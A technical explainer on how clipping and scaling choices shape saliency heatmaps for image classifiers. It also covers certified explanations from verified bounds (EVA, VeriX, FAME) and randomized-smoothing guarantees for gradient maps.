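A lower limit at the 70th percentile blacks out 70 per cent of the pixels. This makes a speckled map look cleaner without changing the network, and the hidden scores may still be large in total. Google Cloud suggests adjusting the limits if the highlighted areas are too noisy, which is reasonable advice for making a readable picture. But someone who adjusts the limits until the speckle disappears can no longer use the clean picture as evidence that the network relies on the object.

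On the made-up map, the lower limit is about 0.070 and the upper limit, at the 99.9th percentile, is about 8.2. The upper limit clips only 0.1 per cent of the pixels, but outliers make up 0.5 per cent, so the scale still extends far beyond the ordinary scores. Most ordinary scores fall below the lower limit and are hidden, and the upper limit is so high that the rest appear almost black.

Google Cloud recommends starting with no clipping for XRAI, a method that scores regions instead of single pixels. The sample configuration sets the percentile limits at 0 and 100.

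Captum's outlier setting, 2 by default, is a percentage of the total attribution rather than of the number of pixels. The program sorts the absolute scores from smallest to largest and adds them up until the sum reaches 98 per cent of the total. The score at that point becomes the cap, which can therefore differ from the 98th percentile.

The scores on the made-up map add up to 772.5, and 2 per cent of that is about 15.5. The two largest scores are 10 and about 9.8, which together exceed 15.5, so Captum sets the cap at about 9.8. This lowers only the largest score, and the picture stays as dark as it was without clipping. To lower the cap to 0.0995, a user would have to raise the setting from 2 to about 36.

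| Rule | Upper limit | Grey level for a score of 0.05 | Grey level for a score of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 10 | 1 | 51 |
| Cap at the 99th percentile | 0.0995 | 128 | 255 |
| Limits at the 70th and 99.9th percentiles | 8.2 | 0 | 61 |
| Captum's default | 9.8 | 1 | 52 |

Captum's rule clips more pixels when the scores are spread more evenly. If they were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the top 1 per cent of pixels would hold about 2 per cent of the total, and the rule would give nearly the same cap as the 99th percentile. As the tail gets heavier, fewer pixels hold 2 per cent of the total, so the rule caps the fewest pixels on the maps that most need clipping. However, it preserves the difference between a strong score and an extreme one, which a cap at the 99th percentile can erase.

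The same rule appears outside Captum. Seldon's *Source code for alibi.utils.visualization* includes plotting code borrowed from it.

A plotting script on GitHub, *visualization.py*, uses "percentile" to mean a share of the total score. One of its functions has default limits of 99.9 and 70, the same numbers as Google Cloud's sample. But it computes the lower limit by adding up scores from the largest downward until they reach 30 per cent of the total. On the made-up map, this puts the lower limit at about 4.1 and leaves 33 pixels visible, whereas a true 70th percentile would leave about 3,000. The script's main function also caps positive scores at 1 before it computes either limit. With that cap, the lower limit would be about 0.088 and roughly 1,270 pixels would remain.

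### What "clipped at the 2nd percentile" could mean

According to the caption of the 2023 figure, the five gradient maps are "clipped at the 2nd percentile" for better visualization. The caption does not mention clipping for any other method. The phrase could mean several things, each of which would give a very different picture of the made-up map.

| Reading | Lower limit | Upper limit | Grey level for a score of 0.05 | Grey level for a score of 2 |
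|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap at the 2nd percentile | none | 0.002 | 255 | 255 |
| Lower limit at the 2nd percentile | 0.002 | none | 1 | 51 |
| Limits at the 2nd and 98th percentiles | 0.002 | 0.0985 | 127 | 255 |
| Cap at the 98th percentile | none | 0.0985 | 129 | 255 |
| Cap on the top 2 per cent of the total | none | 9.8 | 1 | 52 |

If the phrase is taken literally as an upper cap, 98 per cent of the pixels would have the same colour, which can't be the better visualization mentioned in the caption. A lower limit alone would leave the outliers in place and would hardly change a map without negative scores.

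Fel and colleagues most likely clipped the lowest and highest 2 per cent of pixel scores, at the 2nd and 98th percentiles. They are less likely to have capped the top 2 per cent of the total score, because that is Captum's rule and they used Xplique. The caption doesn't specify the exact limits, and Xplique's page explains how the library merges channels but gives no clipping rule.

At VGG-16's image size, each map has 50,176 scores. Limits at the 2nd and 98th percentiles would flatten about 1,000 scores at each end, while the more common cap at the 99th percentile flattens about 500, all at the top. On the most likely reading, then, the five maps lose more of their extreme scores than maps clipped by Smilkov and colleagues' rule.

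The lower limit makes little difference for Saliency and VarGrad, because their lowest scores are close to zero. In a signed map, the bottom 2 per cent are the most negative scores, which may be as important as the most positive ones. If the lower limit is −0.03 and the upper limit is 0.09, rescaling to a range from 0 to 1 puts a score of zero at 0.25. A pixel with no effect then looks moderately important, and a pixel with strong evidence against the class looks black, as if it had no effect.

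SignXAI, a Python library for explanation maps, avoids this by using one cap for both signs. It computes a percentile of the absolute scores, clips the map at plus and minus that percentile, then divides by that value, so zero stays in the centre. With a cap of 0.09, a score of −0.03 becomes −0.33 and appears as a pale shade of the negative colour. Zennit's *Visualizing Results*, a tutorial for another explanation library, compares symmetric and "unaligned" scaling on signed and unsigned versions of the same ripple pattern. It warns that normalisation can greatly change how interpretable a heatmap is.

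Plotting the absolute values would also avoid the problem. But Fel and colleagues don't say in the caption whether they did this for Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, whose formulas in the appendix keep the sign. If they did, a bright pixel in those two maps may be evidence against the class.

### Which properties of the scores survive

Clipping can make two pixels' scores equal, but it never reverses their order. A cap at the 99th percentile makes the top 1 per cent of pixels equal, and these are probably the pixels a reader cares about most. A lower limit at the 70th percentile also makes the bottom 70 per cent equal. Taking absolute values, however, can reverse the order. For example, scores of −3 and 2 become 3 and 2.

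Clipping can preserve more of the scores' order in the displayed picture, because a greyscale picture has only 256 levels. Without a cap, the 9,950 ordinary scores on the made-up map share four levels, so most comparisons between ordinary pixels are ties. With the cap, these scores cover all 256 levels, and the new ties affect only about 100 pixels at the top. Since grey levels create ties in both cases, a test that removes pixels in order of rank should use the original array instead.

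Capping the scores at the 99th percentile lowers the total on the made-up map from 772.5 to about 502.5, and rescaling changes it again. If these were Integrated Gradients scores, they would no longer satisfy completeness, meaning they would not add up to the difference between the class scores at the image and at the baseline. A reader therefore cannot use a clipped heatmap to check completeness or to tell how many points of class score a region contributed. Metrics that correlate the scores with drops in the model's output must also be computed from the unclipped array.

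Even without clipping, rescaling discards the overall size of the scores, since multiplying them all by the same positive number leaves the heatmap unchanged. For this reason, when Singla and colleagues compared explanations based on the gradient alone with explanations that also used second derivatives, they scaled both to the same overall size before measuring the difference. This makes sense for judging whether two maps look alike, but not for judging which image the network is more sensitive to.

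Rescaling maps before subtracting one from another can also mislead. For pictures with two objects, Smilkov and colleagues scaled each class's map to run from 0 to 1, subtracted one from the other, and coloured the result from blue through grey to red. Suppose the largest score is 0.2 on the cat map and 2 on the dog map. A pixel that scores 0.2 for "cat" and 1 for "dog" then has scaled values of 1 and 0.5. The difference is 0.5 in favour of "cat", although the dog score is five times as sensitive to that pixel. The coloured map therefore doesn't show which class score is more sensitive to a pixel. It shows where each class's scores are relatively high, which suits Smilkov and colleagues' purpose of seeing whether a method separates the two objects.

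Top-K sparsification, which some certificates require, discards even more, because it reduces every score to 1 or 0.

### One scale per picture or one for many

Most plotting software computes the limits separately for each map. Suppose a second map has the same pattern as the made-up one, with scores a hundredth as large. The two maps look identical if each is capped and rescaled separately. If both are instead capped at the 99th percentile of their combined 20,000 scores, about 0.0985, a score of 0.05 on the first map gets grey level 129 and the corresponding 0.0005 on the second gets level 1. The second map is then almost black, which correctly shows that the class score is much less sensitive to pixel changes in the second image.

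Tětková and colleagues recommend using one scale for a whole set of explanations. They show one explanation of a barley grain scaled in four ways: by its own maximum, by the maximum over a set of explanations, by its own 99th percentile and by the 99th percentile over the set. They argue that scores from one method should be comparable across pictures, but separate scaling gives the strongest pixel in every map the same shade. They prefer a percentile to a maximum because a single outlier in one picture could otherwise darken every map in the set.

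*Feature Accentuation* (2024) addresses a related problem. Its method exaggerates whatever a chosen class score responds to in a photograph. If the network detects nothing like a school bus in a photograph of an iguana, the method may still draw bus-like features into it, and a viewer could believe they were in the original. The paper therefore uses an attribution map as a mask that hides irrelevant changes. Scaling the mask to its own maximum would make even the faintest school-bus scores look strong. A picture full of bananas could also get a weak mask because the high scores are everywhere. The paper instead scales each map with scores from a large set of natural images, so that a mask can be almost empty or cover the whole picture.

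A shared scale also has drawbacks. The brightness of each map depends on the other pictures in the set, so adding a few pictures with very large scores can darken the rest. A map of weak scores may be too dark to show where its highest scores are, even when that is all the reader wants to know. Equal brightness in the maps also doesn't guarantee equal importance to the decision. A sensitivity of 2 points per unit of brightness matters more when the winning class leads by 1 point than when it leads by 20.

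Using the same scale for different methods makes even less sense, because sensitivities, contributions and variances have different units. Tětková and colleagues plotted the distribution of each method's scores for a single image and found that the ranges differed. Before averaging maps from several methods, they transformed each map's scores to the same bell-shaped distribution, which preserves the ranking of the pixels but not the distances between their scores.

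The five gradient maps in the 2023 figure therefore need separate scales. Readers can compare where the bright pixels are, but a region that is brighter in one map than in another does not mean its effect was larger under the first method.

Separate scaling can also turn a map with almost no signal into a picture with full contrast. Captum prints a warning if the cap is below 0.00001, because dividing by such a small number may give a misleading picture. This threshold is fixed, but the size of a gradient depends on the units used. Partial derivatives are 255 times smaller for a network that takes pixel values from 0 to 255 than for an equivalent network that takes values from 0 to 1. The warning can therefore appear for an informative map or fail to appear for a nearly empty one.

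### Display settings a paper should report

In their checklist for attribution studies, Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to state whether they took absolute values and whether they normalised, clipped, smoothed, thresholded, aggregated or recoloured the scores before showing them. This would improve many captions, but it isn't quite enough for clipping, because "clipped at 2 per cent" can give a pixel on the made-up map grey level 127 or grey level 1, depending on whether the 2 per cent refers to pixels or to total attribution.

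A caption should give both clipping limits and what they are percentages of. It should also state how the researchers merged the channels, whether they took absolute values before or after merging, and whether each map has its own scale. The caption of the 2023 figure gives one percentile and none of the other details.

A colour bar helps only if it shows the original units. Captum omits the bar by default, and when a user turns it on, the bar shows the rescaled values, which run to 1 on every map. Printing the cap and the largest score next to the picture would be more useful. For the made-up map, these are 0.0995 and 10, so a reader can see that some white pixels have scores about 100 times the cap.

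## Certified explanations from verified bounds

Fel and colleagues produced the map they show beside the five gradient maps with their own method, EVA (Explaining using Verified perturbation Analysis). EVA computes verified bounds on the class scores twice, once with every pixel free to change and once with one region held fixed. A region scores high if holding it fixed greatly reduces how far another class's score could rise above the predicted class's score. Other researchers use verification to find a set of pixels that guarantees the decision, a different kind of explanation with a stronger proof.

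### How bounds pass through a network

The simplest way to compute verified bounds is interval propagation. It starts with a range for every pixel and works out a range for every unit, layer by layer. The lower limit of a weighted sum uses the low end of each input with a positive weight and the high end of each input with a negative weight. The upper limit does the reverse. Applying the ReLU to both limits then gives the range of the unit's output.

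The saturated pixel of the three-pixel example shows how loose these limits can be. Its term in the class score is $2\min(x_1, 0.5)$, which a ReLU network computes as $2x_1 - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 0.5)$. The pixel's value is 1. Suppose it can change by up to 1 in either direction, so that it lies between 0 and 2:

1. $x_1 - 0.5$ lies between −0.5 and 1.5.
2. The ReLU of this lies between 0 and 1.5.
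3. $2x_1$ lies between 0 and 4, and twice the ReLU lies between 0 and 3, so their difference lies between −3 and 4.

The term actually stays between 0 and 1. It could reach −3 only if the pixel were 0 in one part of the formula and 2 in the other. Interval propagation allows this because it keeps only the range of each part and loses the fact that both depend on the same pixel.

Linear relaxation keeps track of this dependence by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. For $x_1$ between 0 and 2, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 0.5)$ never rises above the line $0.75x_1$, which joins its two end values, and never falls below $x_1 - 0.5$. Substituting these lines gives

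$$0.5\,x_1 \;\le\; 2x_1 - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 0.5) \;\le\; 1$$

Since $x_1$ is at least 0, the term lies between 0 and 1, which is the exact range. Linear relaxation is rarely exact in a deep network. Each ReLU that could be on or off leaves a gap between its two lines, and the gaps tend to build up from layer to layer.

Forward methods compute intervals or linear bounds layer by layer, from the pixels to the class scores. CROWN, a widely used backward method, starts at the class scores and works back through the layers, replacing each with linear bounds until the scores are bounded by linear functions of the pixels. Exact methods also exist for ReLU networks, but exact verification is NP-complete, so the time they need can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

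Bounds from a relaxation can prove that no other class can overtake the predicted one. If they don't rule out another class, the decision may still be safe, because the bounds may just be too loose to prove it.

### How EVA scores a region

EVA starts from a quantity called adversarial overlap. Let $c$ be the predicted class and $\mathcal{B}$ the set of allowed changes $\delta$, for instance all changes of at most $\varepsilon$ at each pixel. The overlap is the largest lead that any other class can gain over $c$:

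$$AO(x, \mathcal{B}) = \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{B},\; c' \ne c} \; f_{c'}(x + \delta) - f_c(x + \delta)$$

A positive overlap means that some image in the perturbation ball is assigned a different class. If the overlap is negative, every image in the ball is assigned the predicted class, and the overlap's absolute value is the smallest margin in the ball between that class's score and the next highest.

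Finding the exact maximum is usually impractical, so EVA computes an upper limit for it. With $\overline{f}$ and $\underline{f}$ for the verified upper and lower bounds on a class score,

$$\overline{AO}(x, \mathcal{B}) = \max_{c' \ne c} \; \overline{f}_{c'} - \underline{f}_c$$

This formula adds some looseness of its own because the two class scores may reach their limits on different images. Suppose that $f_A = x$ and $f_B = x - 1$, with $x$ between 0 and 2. Class B always scores 1 point lower than class A, so the true overlap is −1. But the formula subtracts A's lower bound, 0, from B's upper bound, 1, and gives 1.

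The score of a region $u$ is the drop in this upper limit when the pixels in $u$ have to keep their original values:

$$\text{EVA}(u) = \overline{AO}(x, \mathcal{B}) - \overline{AO}(x, \mathcal{B}_u)$$

Here $\mathcal{B}_u$ contains only the changes that leave $u$ unchanged. To make a map, Fel and colleagues divide the picture into a 12 × 12 grid and compute one score per cell. The overlap with every pixel free is the same for all cells, so a map needs 145 overlap calculations, one for the whole picture and one for each of the 144 cells. These calculations are independent, so they can run in parallel.

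At VGG-16's input size, each grid cell covers about 350 pixels, which all get the same score. The grid therefore prevents single-pixel speckle, however erratic the network's gradients are.

### A two-pixel example

For example, a classifier might score class A as $f_A = 3x_1 + x_2$ and class B as $f_B = 3$. For the image (1, 1), class A wins by 4 to 3. Each pixel can change by up to 0.5. Class B's score is constant, so the overlap is 3 minus the lowest score that A can reach.

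| Pixels free to change | Lowest score for A | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 · 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 | 1 |
| Only pixel 2 (pixel 1 held fixed) | 3 · 1 + 0.5 = 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Only pixel 1 (pixel 2 held fixed) | 3 · 0.5 + 1 = 2.5 | 0.5 |

The EVA scores are 1 − (−0.5) = 1.5 for pixel 1 and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for pixel 2. The gradient of $f_A$ is (3, 1), so these scores are the Saliency scores multiplied by the radius of 0.5. After rescaling for display, the two heatmaps would be identical.

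So EVA essentially measures sensitivity. On a real network, its map can differ from a Saliency map because the class scores are not linear over the ball and the bounds are loose. The grid can also cause differences, as can the other class's score, which is constant here but normally changes with the pixels.

The three-pixel example shows the effect of non-linearity. Its class score is $2\min(x_1, 0.5) + 0.5\,x_2 + x_3^2$ and its picture is (1, 0, 1). We again assume that the other class has a constant score and the formula also applies to pixel values below 0 and above 1.

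| Radius and type of bounds | Pixel 1 (saturated) | Pixel 2 (black) | Pixel 3 (curved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, exact | 0 | 0.1 | 0.36 |
| 0.6, exact | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.84 |
| 1, exact | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.2, interval propagation for pixel 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.36 |

At a radius of 0.2, EVA misses the saturated pixel, as Saliency does. At a radius of 1, the ball includes pictures in which this pixel is black, and the pixel's EVA score equals its Integrated Gradients attribution from a black baseline. The choice of radius therefore affects an EVA map much as the choice of baseline affects an Integrated Gradients map. The image's black pixel gets a nonzero score only because the ball includes values darker than black. Without them, its score would be 0 at every radius.

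In the last row, the saturated pixel ranks first even though it cannot change the class score within the ball. Interval propagation bounds its term between 0.2 and 1.8, although the term is always 1, and EVA counts the 0.8 gap between the lower bound and the true value as importance.

Fel and colleagues hold a region fixed and let all other pixels vary, instead of varying the region alone, because pixels often act together. Suppose a class loses its lead only if two pixels both darken. Varying either pixel alone doesn't remove the lead, so both would appear unimportant. Holding either one fixed preserves the lead, so EVA counts both as important.

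The opposite problem arises when either pixel alone can produce the full effect. Holding one fixed then changes nothing, because the other can still produce it, so both pixels score zero. Two regions with the same information can therefore both look unimportant on an EVA map. The scores also don't add up to a fixed total, because when two pixels act together, each pixel's score includes the whole effect.

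### What the bounds guarantee

Each verified overlap is an upper limit that holds for every picture in the ball, so if it is below zero, no allowed change alters the decision. But the score on the map is the difference between two upper limits, which can be higher or lower than a region's true importance. For example, if the true overlap is 1 with all pixels free and 0.4 with the region held fixed, the region's true importance is 0.6. Upper limits of 1.5 and 1.4 would give a score of 0.1, and upper limits of 2 and 0.5 would give 1.5. Certifying the importance would also require lower limits on both overlaps, for instance from adversarial pictures that an attack has found.

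An EVA map therefore certifies neither the scores nor their order. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism of methods that mix verification with statistics, citing EVA as an example and arguing that such methods often lose the mathematical properties of the explanation. Mélanie Ducoffe, one of EVA's inventors, also co-wrote *FAME*.

Fel and colleagues prove that EVA's ranking is optimal under one test, Robustness-S<sub>r</sub>, which allows only the highest-ranked pixels to change and measures the distance to the nearest picture that gets a different class. A shorter distance means a better ranking. The theorem assumes that there is exactly one nearest adversarial picture and that the ball just reaches it. Holding any of its altered pixels fixed then removes that picture from the ball and lowers the overlap, while holding any other pixel fixed changes nothing.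 EVA therefore ranks all the altered pixels first, and if there are $k$ of them, no other choice of $k$ pixels would do better.

The proof assumes exact overlaps, but EVA computes upper limits. The other assumptions are also hard to meet when distance means the largest change at any pixel, as it did for Fel and colleagues. If a pixel has no effect on the class scores, it can take any value within the radius without changing the distance, so the nearest adversarial picture is not unique. In the two-pixel example, the nearest picture at which the two classes tie is unique, but it darkens both pixels by 0.25. The theorem then guarantees only that the ranking is optimal once both pixels are selected, which is true of any ranking.

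A second theorem shows that an EVA score can change by at most $4L(\varepsilon + r)$ when the picture moves by a distance $r$, where $L$ is the fastest rate at which the class scores can change. This limit is looser than necessary, since it is still $4L\varepsilon$ when the picture doesn't move. Comparing the effect of the same change $\delta$ on both pictures gives a limit of $4Lr$ for each region's score under the same assumptions. Both limits again apply to exact overlaps, so they don't limit how much loose bounds might vary between neighbouring pictures.

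### Do tighter bounds give better maps?

Fel and colleagues tested several kinds of bounds on MNIST, using a five-layer fully connected network that classified over 98 per cent of the test digits correctly. They measured tightness by the average verified overlap. The true overlap is unknown but does not depend on the kind of bound, so a lower average means tighter bounds.

They then scored the maps with the deletion and insertion tests, Robustness-S<sub>r</sub> and μFidelity. μFidelity replaces random sets of pixels, each covering a fifth of the picture, and correlates the drop in the output with the total score of the replaced pixels. The bottom row of the table gives results for a version of EVA that estimates the overlap from random pictures in the ball and uses no verified bounds.

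| Bounds | Average overlap | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | μFidelity (higher is better) | Robustness-S<sub>r</sub> (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | 4.58 | 0.148 | 0.588 | 0.222 | 0.077 |
| Forward | 2.66 | 0.150 | 0.580 | 0.209 | 0.078 |
| Backward (CROWN) | 2.36 | 0.115 | 0.607 | 0.274 | 0.074 |
| All three combined | 1.55 | 0.089 | 0.736 | 0.428 | 0.069 |
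| Random samples only | – | 0.101 | 0.621 | 0.378 | 0.067 |

Fel and colleagues conclude that tighter bounds give better explanations. The combined bounds are the tightest, and their maps score best of the four verified versions on every test. But maps from forward bounds score slightly worse than maps from intervals on all four tests, even though forward bounds are much tighter.

Random sampling did better than each of the three kinds of bounds used alone. So loose bounds can produce a worse map than no verified bounds, probably because their slack affects the scores, as it does for the saturated pixel. The combined bounds beat sampling on three of the four tests and took less than a tenth of the time, so verification was worthwhile on this small network.

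### The hybrid version for ImageNet

VGG-16 is too large for verified bounds throughout, so Fel and colleagues made the ImageNet maps with a hybrid version of EVA:

1. Draw random pictures from the perturbation ball and run each through the network up to the penultimate layer, which has 4,096 units.
2. Record the lowest and highest activation of each unit.
3. Treat these values as bounds and propagate them to the class scores with a verification method.
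4. Repeat the procedure with each grid cell held fixed, and subtract the overlaps as before.

They suggest that this version may be a good compromise until verification methods improve, even though it loses the guarantee. In VGG-16, only one weighted sum lies between the penultimate layer and the class scores, so verification covers a single layer and sampling covers the rest of the network.

Sampling makes the ranges too narrow, because random pictures rarely come near the extremes. For example, if a unit adds up all 150,528 numbers in the picture, and each number can change by up to $\varepsilon$, the sum can change by up to $150{,}528\,\varepsilon$. If the changes are random and spread evenly over their range, the standard deviation of the sum is only $224\,\varepsilon$, so even the most extreme of several thousand random pictures would probably reach less than 1 per cent of the true limit.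 This is an extreme case, but any unit that depends on many pixels has the same problem to some degree.

Propagating the ranges through the last layer makes them too wide, because it lets all 4,096 activations reach their limits at once, which may be impossible for any real picture. The final overlap can therefore be above or below the true one, so a negative value no longer proves that the decision is safe. The hybrid map probably depends more on how the network responds to typical random noise than on the worst case in the ball.

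### Sets of pixels that guarantee the decision

In the two-pixel example, the overlap is −0.5 when pixel 1 is held fixed, so no allowed change to pixel 2 can alter the decision. A set of pixels with this property is called a sufficient explanation, or an abductive explanation. It is minimal if removing any pixel breaks the guarantee. Pixel 1 alone is a minimal sufficient explanation.

EVA computes the overlap that would certify such a set but displays only the difference between two overlaps. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, search for the set directly. VeriX starts with every pixel fixed and goes through them one at a time:

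1. Free the next pixel, together with all the pixels freed so far.
2. Run a verifier to check whether any allowed change to these pixels alters the decision.
3. If none does, leave the pixel free. Otherwise, fix it again and add it to the explanation.

On the two-pixel example, VeriX can free pixel 2 because A's score stays at 3.5 or more. Freeing pixel 1 as well could lower A's score to 2, below B's 3, so pixel 1 stays in the explanation. For each pixel VeriX keeps, the verifier returns an altered image that the classifier assigns to a different class.

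The set of pixels is sufficient as long as the verifier never accepts an unsafe change. For the set to be minimal, the verifier must also find a proof whenever one exists, and relaxed bounds sometimes miss one. When Wu and colleagues replaced their exact verifier with relaxed bounds on MNIST, the average set grew from 181 to 331 of the 784 pixels, though the larger sets still guaranteed the decision.

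A minimal set need not be the smallest sufficient set. Boumazouza and colleagues give an example with three inputs in which fixing input 1 alone is sufficient. Fixing inputs 2 and 3 together is also sufficient, and the pair is minimal because neither is sufficient alone. A picture can have many minimal sets, and the proof doesn't show that any particular one is the network's real reason.

The guarantee also depends on the radius. In VeriX, the pixels outside the set are irrelevant only in the sense that changing them by up to $\varepsilon$ can't alter the decision. For one handwritten 0, every pixel was irrelevant at a radius of 1 per cent of the brightness range, so the explanation was empty. Larger changes, such as turning some of those pixels from black to white, could still alter the decision.

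### What the sets look like

Each pixel is either in a sufficient set or not, so there are no scores to clip. On MNIST, the sets contain part of the digit and many scattered pixels from the black background. Wu and colleagues explain that for a handwritten 2, the background pixels have to stay dark to rule out a 0 or a 3. Gradient-Input, in contrast, gives every black pixel a score of zero. On GTSRB traffic signs, the sets for a convolutional network fell mostly on the sign itself, such as on the number in a speed limit.

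Part of this tidy appearance comes from the order in which VeriX tests the pixels. It first deletes or inverts each pixel individually to measure how much the class score changes, then tests the pixels from least to most sensitive. By the time it reaches the most sensitive pixels, many others are already free, so these are the most likely to stay in the set. With a random order on MNIST, the average set had 294 pixels instead of 181, and the pictures made less sense to a viewer. When a set falls on the object, this is partly because of the simple sensitivity map used to order the pixels, which the proof doesn't cover. Sets from either order have the same guarantee.

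Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, tested whether two methods without a verifier, Anchors and SIS, also find sufficient sets. Both search for sets of pixels that preserve the decision in sampled pictures. On 100 pictures per collection, Anchors found a sufficient set for 25 per cent of MNIST digits, 17 per cent of traffic signs and 3 per cent of CIFAR-10 photographs. SIS did so for 22, 6 and 0 per cent. Neither method is meant to guarantee sufficiency over a whole perturbation ball, but the results show that a set that preserves the decision in samples may fail on other pictures in the ball.

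### Cost and scale

VeriX needs one verifier call per pixel, and each call solves an NP-complete problem. Computing an explanation took about three minutes for an MNIST digit and fourteen minutes for a traffic sign.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, introduced VeriX+, a faster version of VeriX. It computes a verified lower bound on the predicted class score with each pixel freed on its own, then tests the pixels with the highest bounds first. It tries to free pixels in batches, splitting a batch in half if the verifier rejects it. On a convolutional network for traffic signs, the average set shrank from 569 to 356 pixels and the time fell from 1,898 to 251 seconds. The sets also tended to be larger when the network was wrong. On a fully connected MNIST network, they averaged 177 pixels for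 correctly classified digits and 399 for misclassified ones.

Bassan and colleagues save time by verifying a smaller network. They merge units that behave alike and replace exact outputs with ranges wide enough to cover the error from merging. A set of inputs that is sufficient for the smaller network is therefore also sufficient for the original. They illustrate the method with three inputs and two classes. When only input 3 is fixed, the merged network puts the winning class between 17 and 59 and the other between 4 and 28. These ranges overlap, so they don't establish whether input 3 is sufficient. Splitting one of the merged units off again gives ranges of 37 to 55 and 8 to 22, which no longer overlap and so prove that input 3 is sufficient.

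On real pictures, this cut the average time from 208 to 122 seconds for MNIST and from 1,838 to 1,181 seconds for CIFAR-10. For traffic signs, the average fell from 23,504 to 10,235 seconds, which is still almost three hours for one small picture.

*FAME* uses linear relaxation to free many pixels at once. It computes the most that each pixel could reduce the predicted class's lead over another class, and frees pixels as long as the sum of these reductions stays within the lead. In the two-pixel example, the lead is 1 and the maximum reductions are 1.5 for pixel 1 and 0.5 for pixel 2, the same as the EVA scores, so only pixel 2 can be freed. After each round, the method recomputes the bounds under tighter limits on which pixels can change, which often lets it free more.

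Boumazouza and colleagues compared their method, *FAME*, with VeriX+ on four networks, at a radius of 5 per cent for MNIST and 1 per cent for traffic signs. They also combined the two, using *FAME* to shorten the search and VeriX+ to finish it. Each entry gives the average number of pixels in the set and the average time.

| Network | VeriX+ | FAME | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 pixels, 13.9 s | 225 pixels, 8.8 s | 224 pixels, 13.7 s |
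| MNIST, convolutional | 160 pixels, 56.7 s | 122 pixels, 5.6 s | 114 pixels, 33.8 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 pixels, 56.2 s | 333 pixels, 5.3 s | 333 pixels, 9.3 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 pixels, 185.0 s | 322 pixels, 7.4 s | 322 pixels, 138.1 s |

They describe the reductions in size as consistent, but their sets were larger than those of VeriX+ on the fully connected traffic-sign network. The gain in speed is clearer. These numbers can be compared only within one paper, since Wu and colleagues report an average of about 180 pixels for VeriX+ on their own fully connected MNIST network.

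Boumazouza and colleagues also explained a small ResNet, a deeper type of network, on CIFAR-10, and believe these are the first formal explanations for such an architecture. They also report that the bounds become looser with depth. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 1,024 pixels, and a VGG-16 input has 50,176, 49 times as many. None of these experiments produced a provably sufficient set for an ImageNet photograph.

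## Certifying gradient maps by randomized smoothing

A change too small to see can rearrange an image's gradient map while the prediction stays the same, so researchers want guarantees about the map itself. Randomized smoothing gives such a guarantee, and it works on ImageNet networks because it only needs results from many noisy copies of the image. A verifier, by contrast, can prove that a set of pixels guarantees the classifier's decision.

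### How much the maps can change

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested 512 ImageNet photographs that a small network classified correctly. They compared the maps from the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT before and after altering the images. In one test they randomly raised or lowered every colour value by 8 levels, presumably out of 255. On average, fewer than 30 per cent of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000. Two unrelated rankings of a 224 by 224 image would share about 2 per cent of their top 1,000 pixels, so the map had not become random, and its overall shape mostly survived.

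Changes designed to disturb the map had a much larger effect. In a photograph of a trailer truck, the highlighted region moved to a cloud above the truck. The predicted class never changed, and the network's confidence hardly changed. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disturb.

In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) altered images so that their maps resembled a target chosen in advance. For example, they made the map for a photograph of a dog look like the map for a photograph of a cat. They tested six methods on VGG-16, including the gradient, Gradient-Input and Integrated Gradients, using 100 images for each. Every image kept its class, and the median change in the network's output was around 0.001. Results were comparable on three other networks.

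Ordinary Gaussian noise can also change explanations. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018), adding it to a handwritten digit barely changed the class probability but changed the explanations considerably.

Dombrowski and colleagues use geometry to explain the problem. Images with the same class score form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, a small step along it leaves the score unchanged but turns the gradient in a new direction. The kinks in a ReLU network are extreme bends of this kind. Replacing the ReLUs with a smooth approximation when computing the map made manipulation much harder, and so did SmoothGrad, even when the attack took the smoothing into account. These results are good evidence that smoothing protects the maps, but only against the attacks they tried.

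Ghorbani and colleagues add that both maps are correct, each for its own image, so the network is fragile, not the method.

### How averaging produces a guarantee

Randomized smoothing was first used to certify a classifier's decision by taking the most frequent class over many noisy copies of an image. The guarantee holds because an average over noise can change only so fast as the image changes.

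Suppose a quantity computed from an image always lies between 0 and 1, and let $p$ be its average over copies of the image with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $\Phi(z)$ be the probability that a standard Gaussian value falls below $z$, and let $\Phi^{-1}$ be its inverse; for example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28. If the image moves by a Euclidean distance $d$ (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values), then $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ changes by at most $d/\sigma$.

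Suppose $\sigma = 0.2$, $d = 0.03$ and a pixel's average is 0.9. The standard normal quantile of 0.9 is 1.28, and it can fall by at most $d/\sigma = 0.15$, so the average cannot drop below 0.87. By the same bound, a pixel with an average of 0.8 cannot rise above 0.84, so the first pixel has a higher average than the second at every image within distance $d$.

This holds for any network, and proving it doesn't require analyzing the layers, whereas computing verified bounds does. Two nearby images have almost the same distribution of noisy copies, so the maps averaged over those copies must be similar.

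### Why SmoothGrad has to be sparsified first

In *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) applied the limit to SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. The limit needs scores between 0 and 1, so they took the absolute values of each copy's gradient and divided them by the largest one before averaging, but the resulting guarantees were almost useless.

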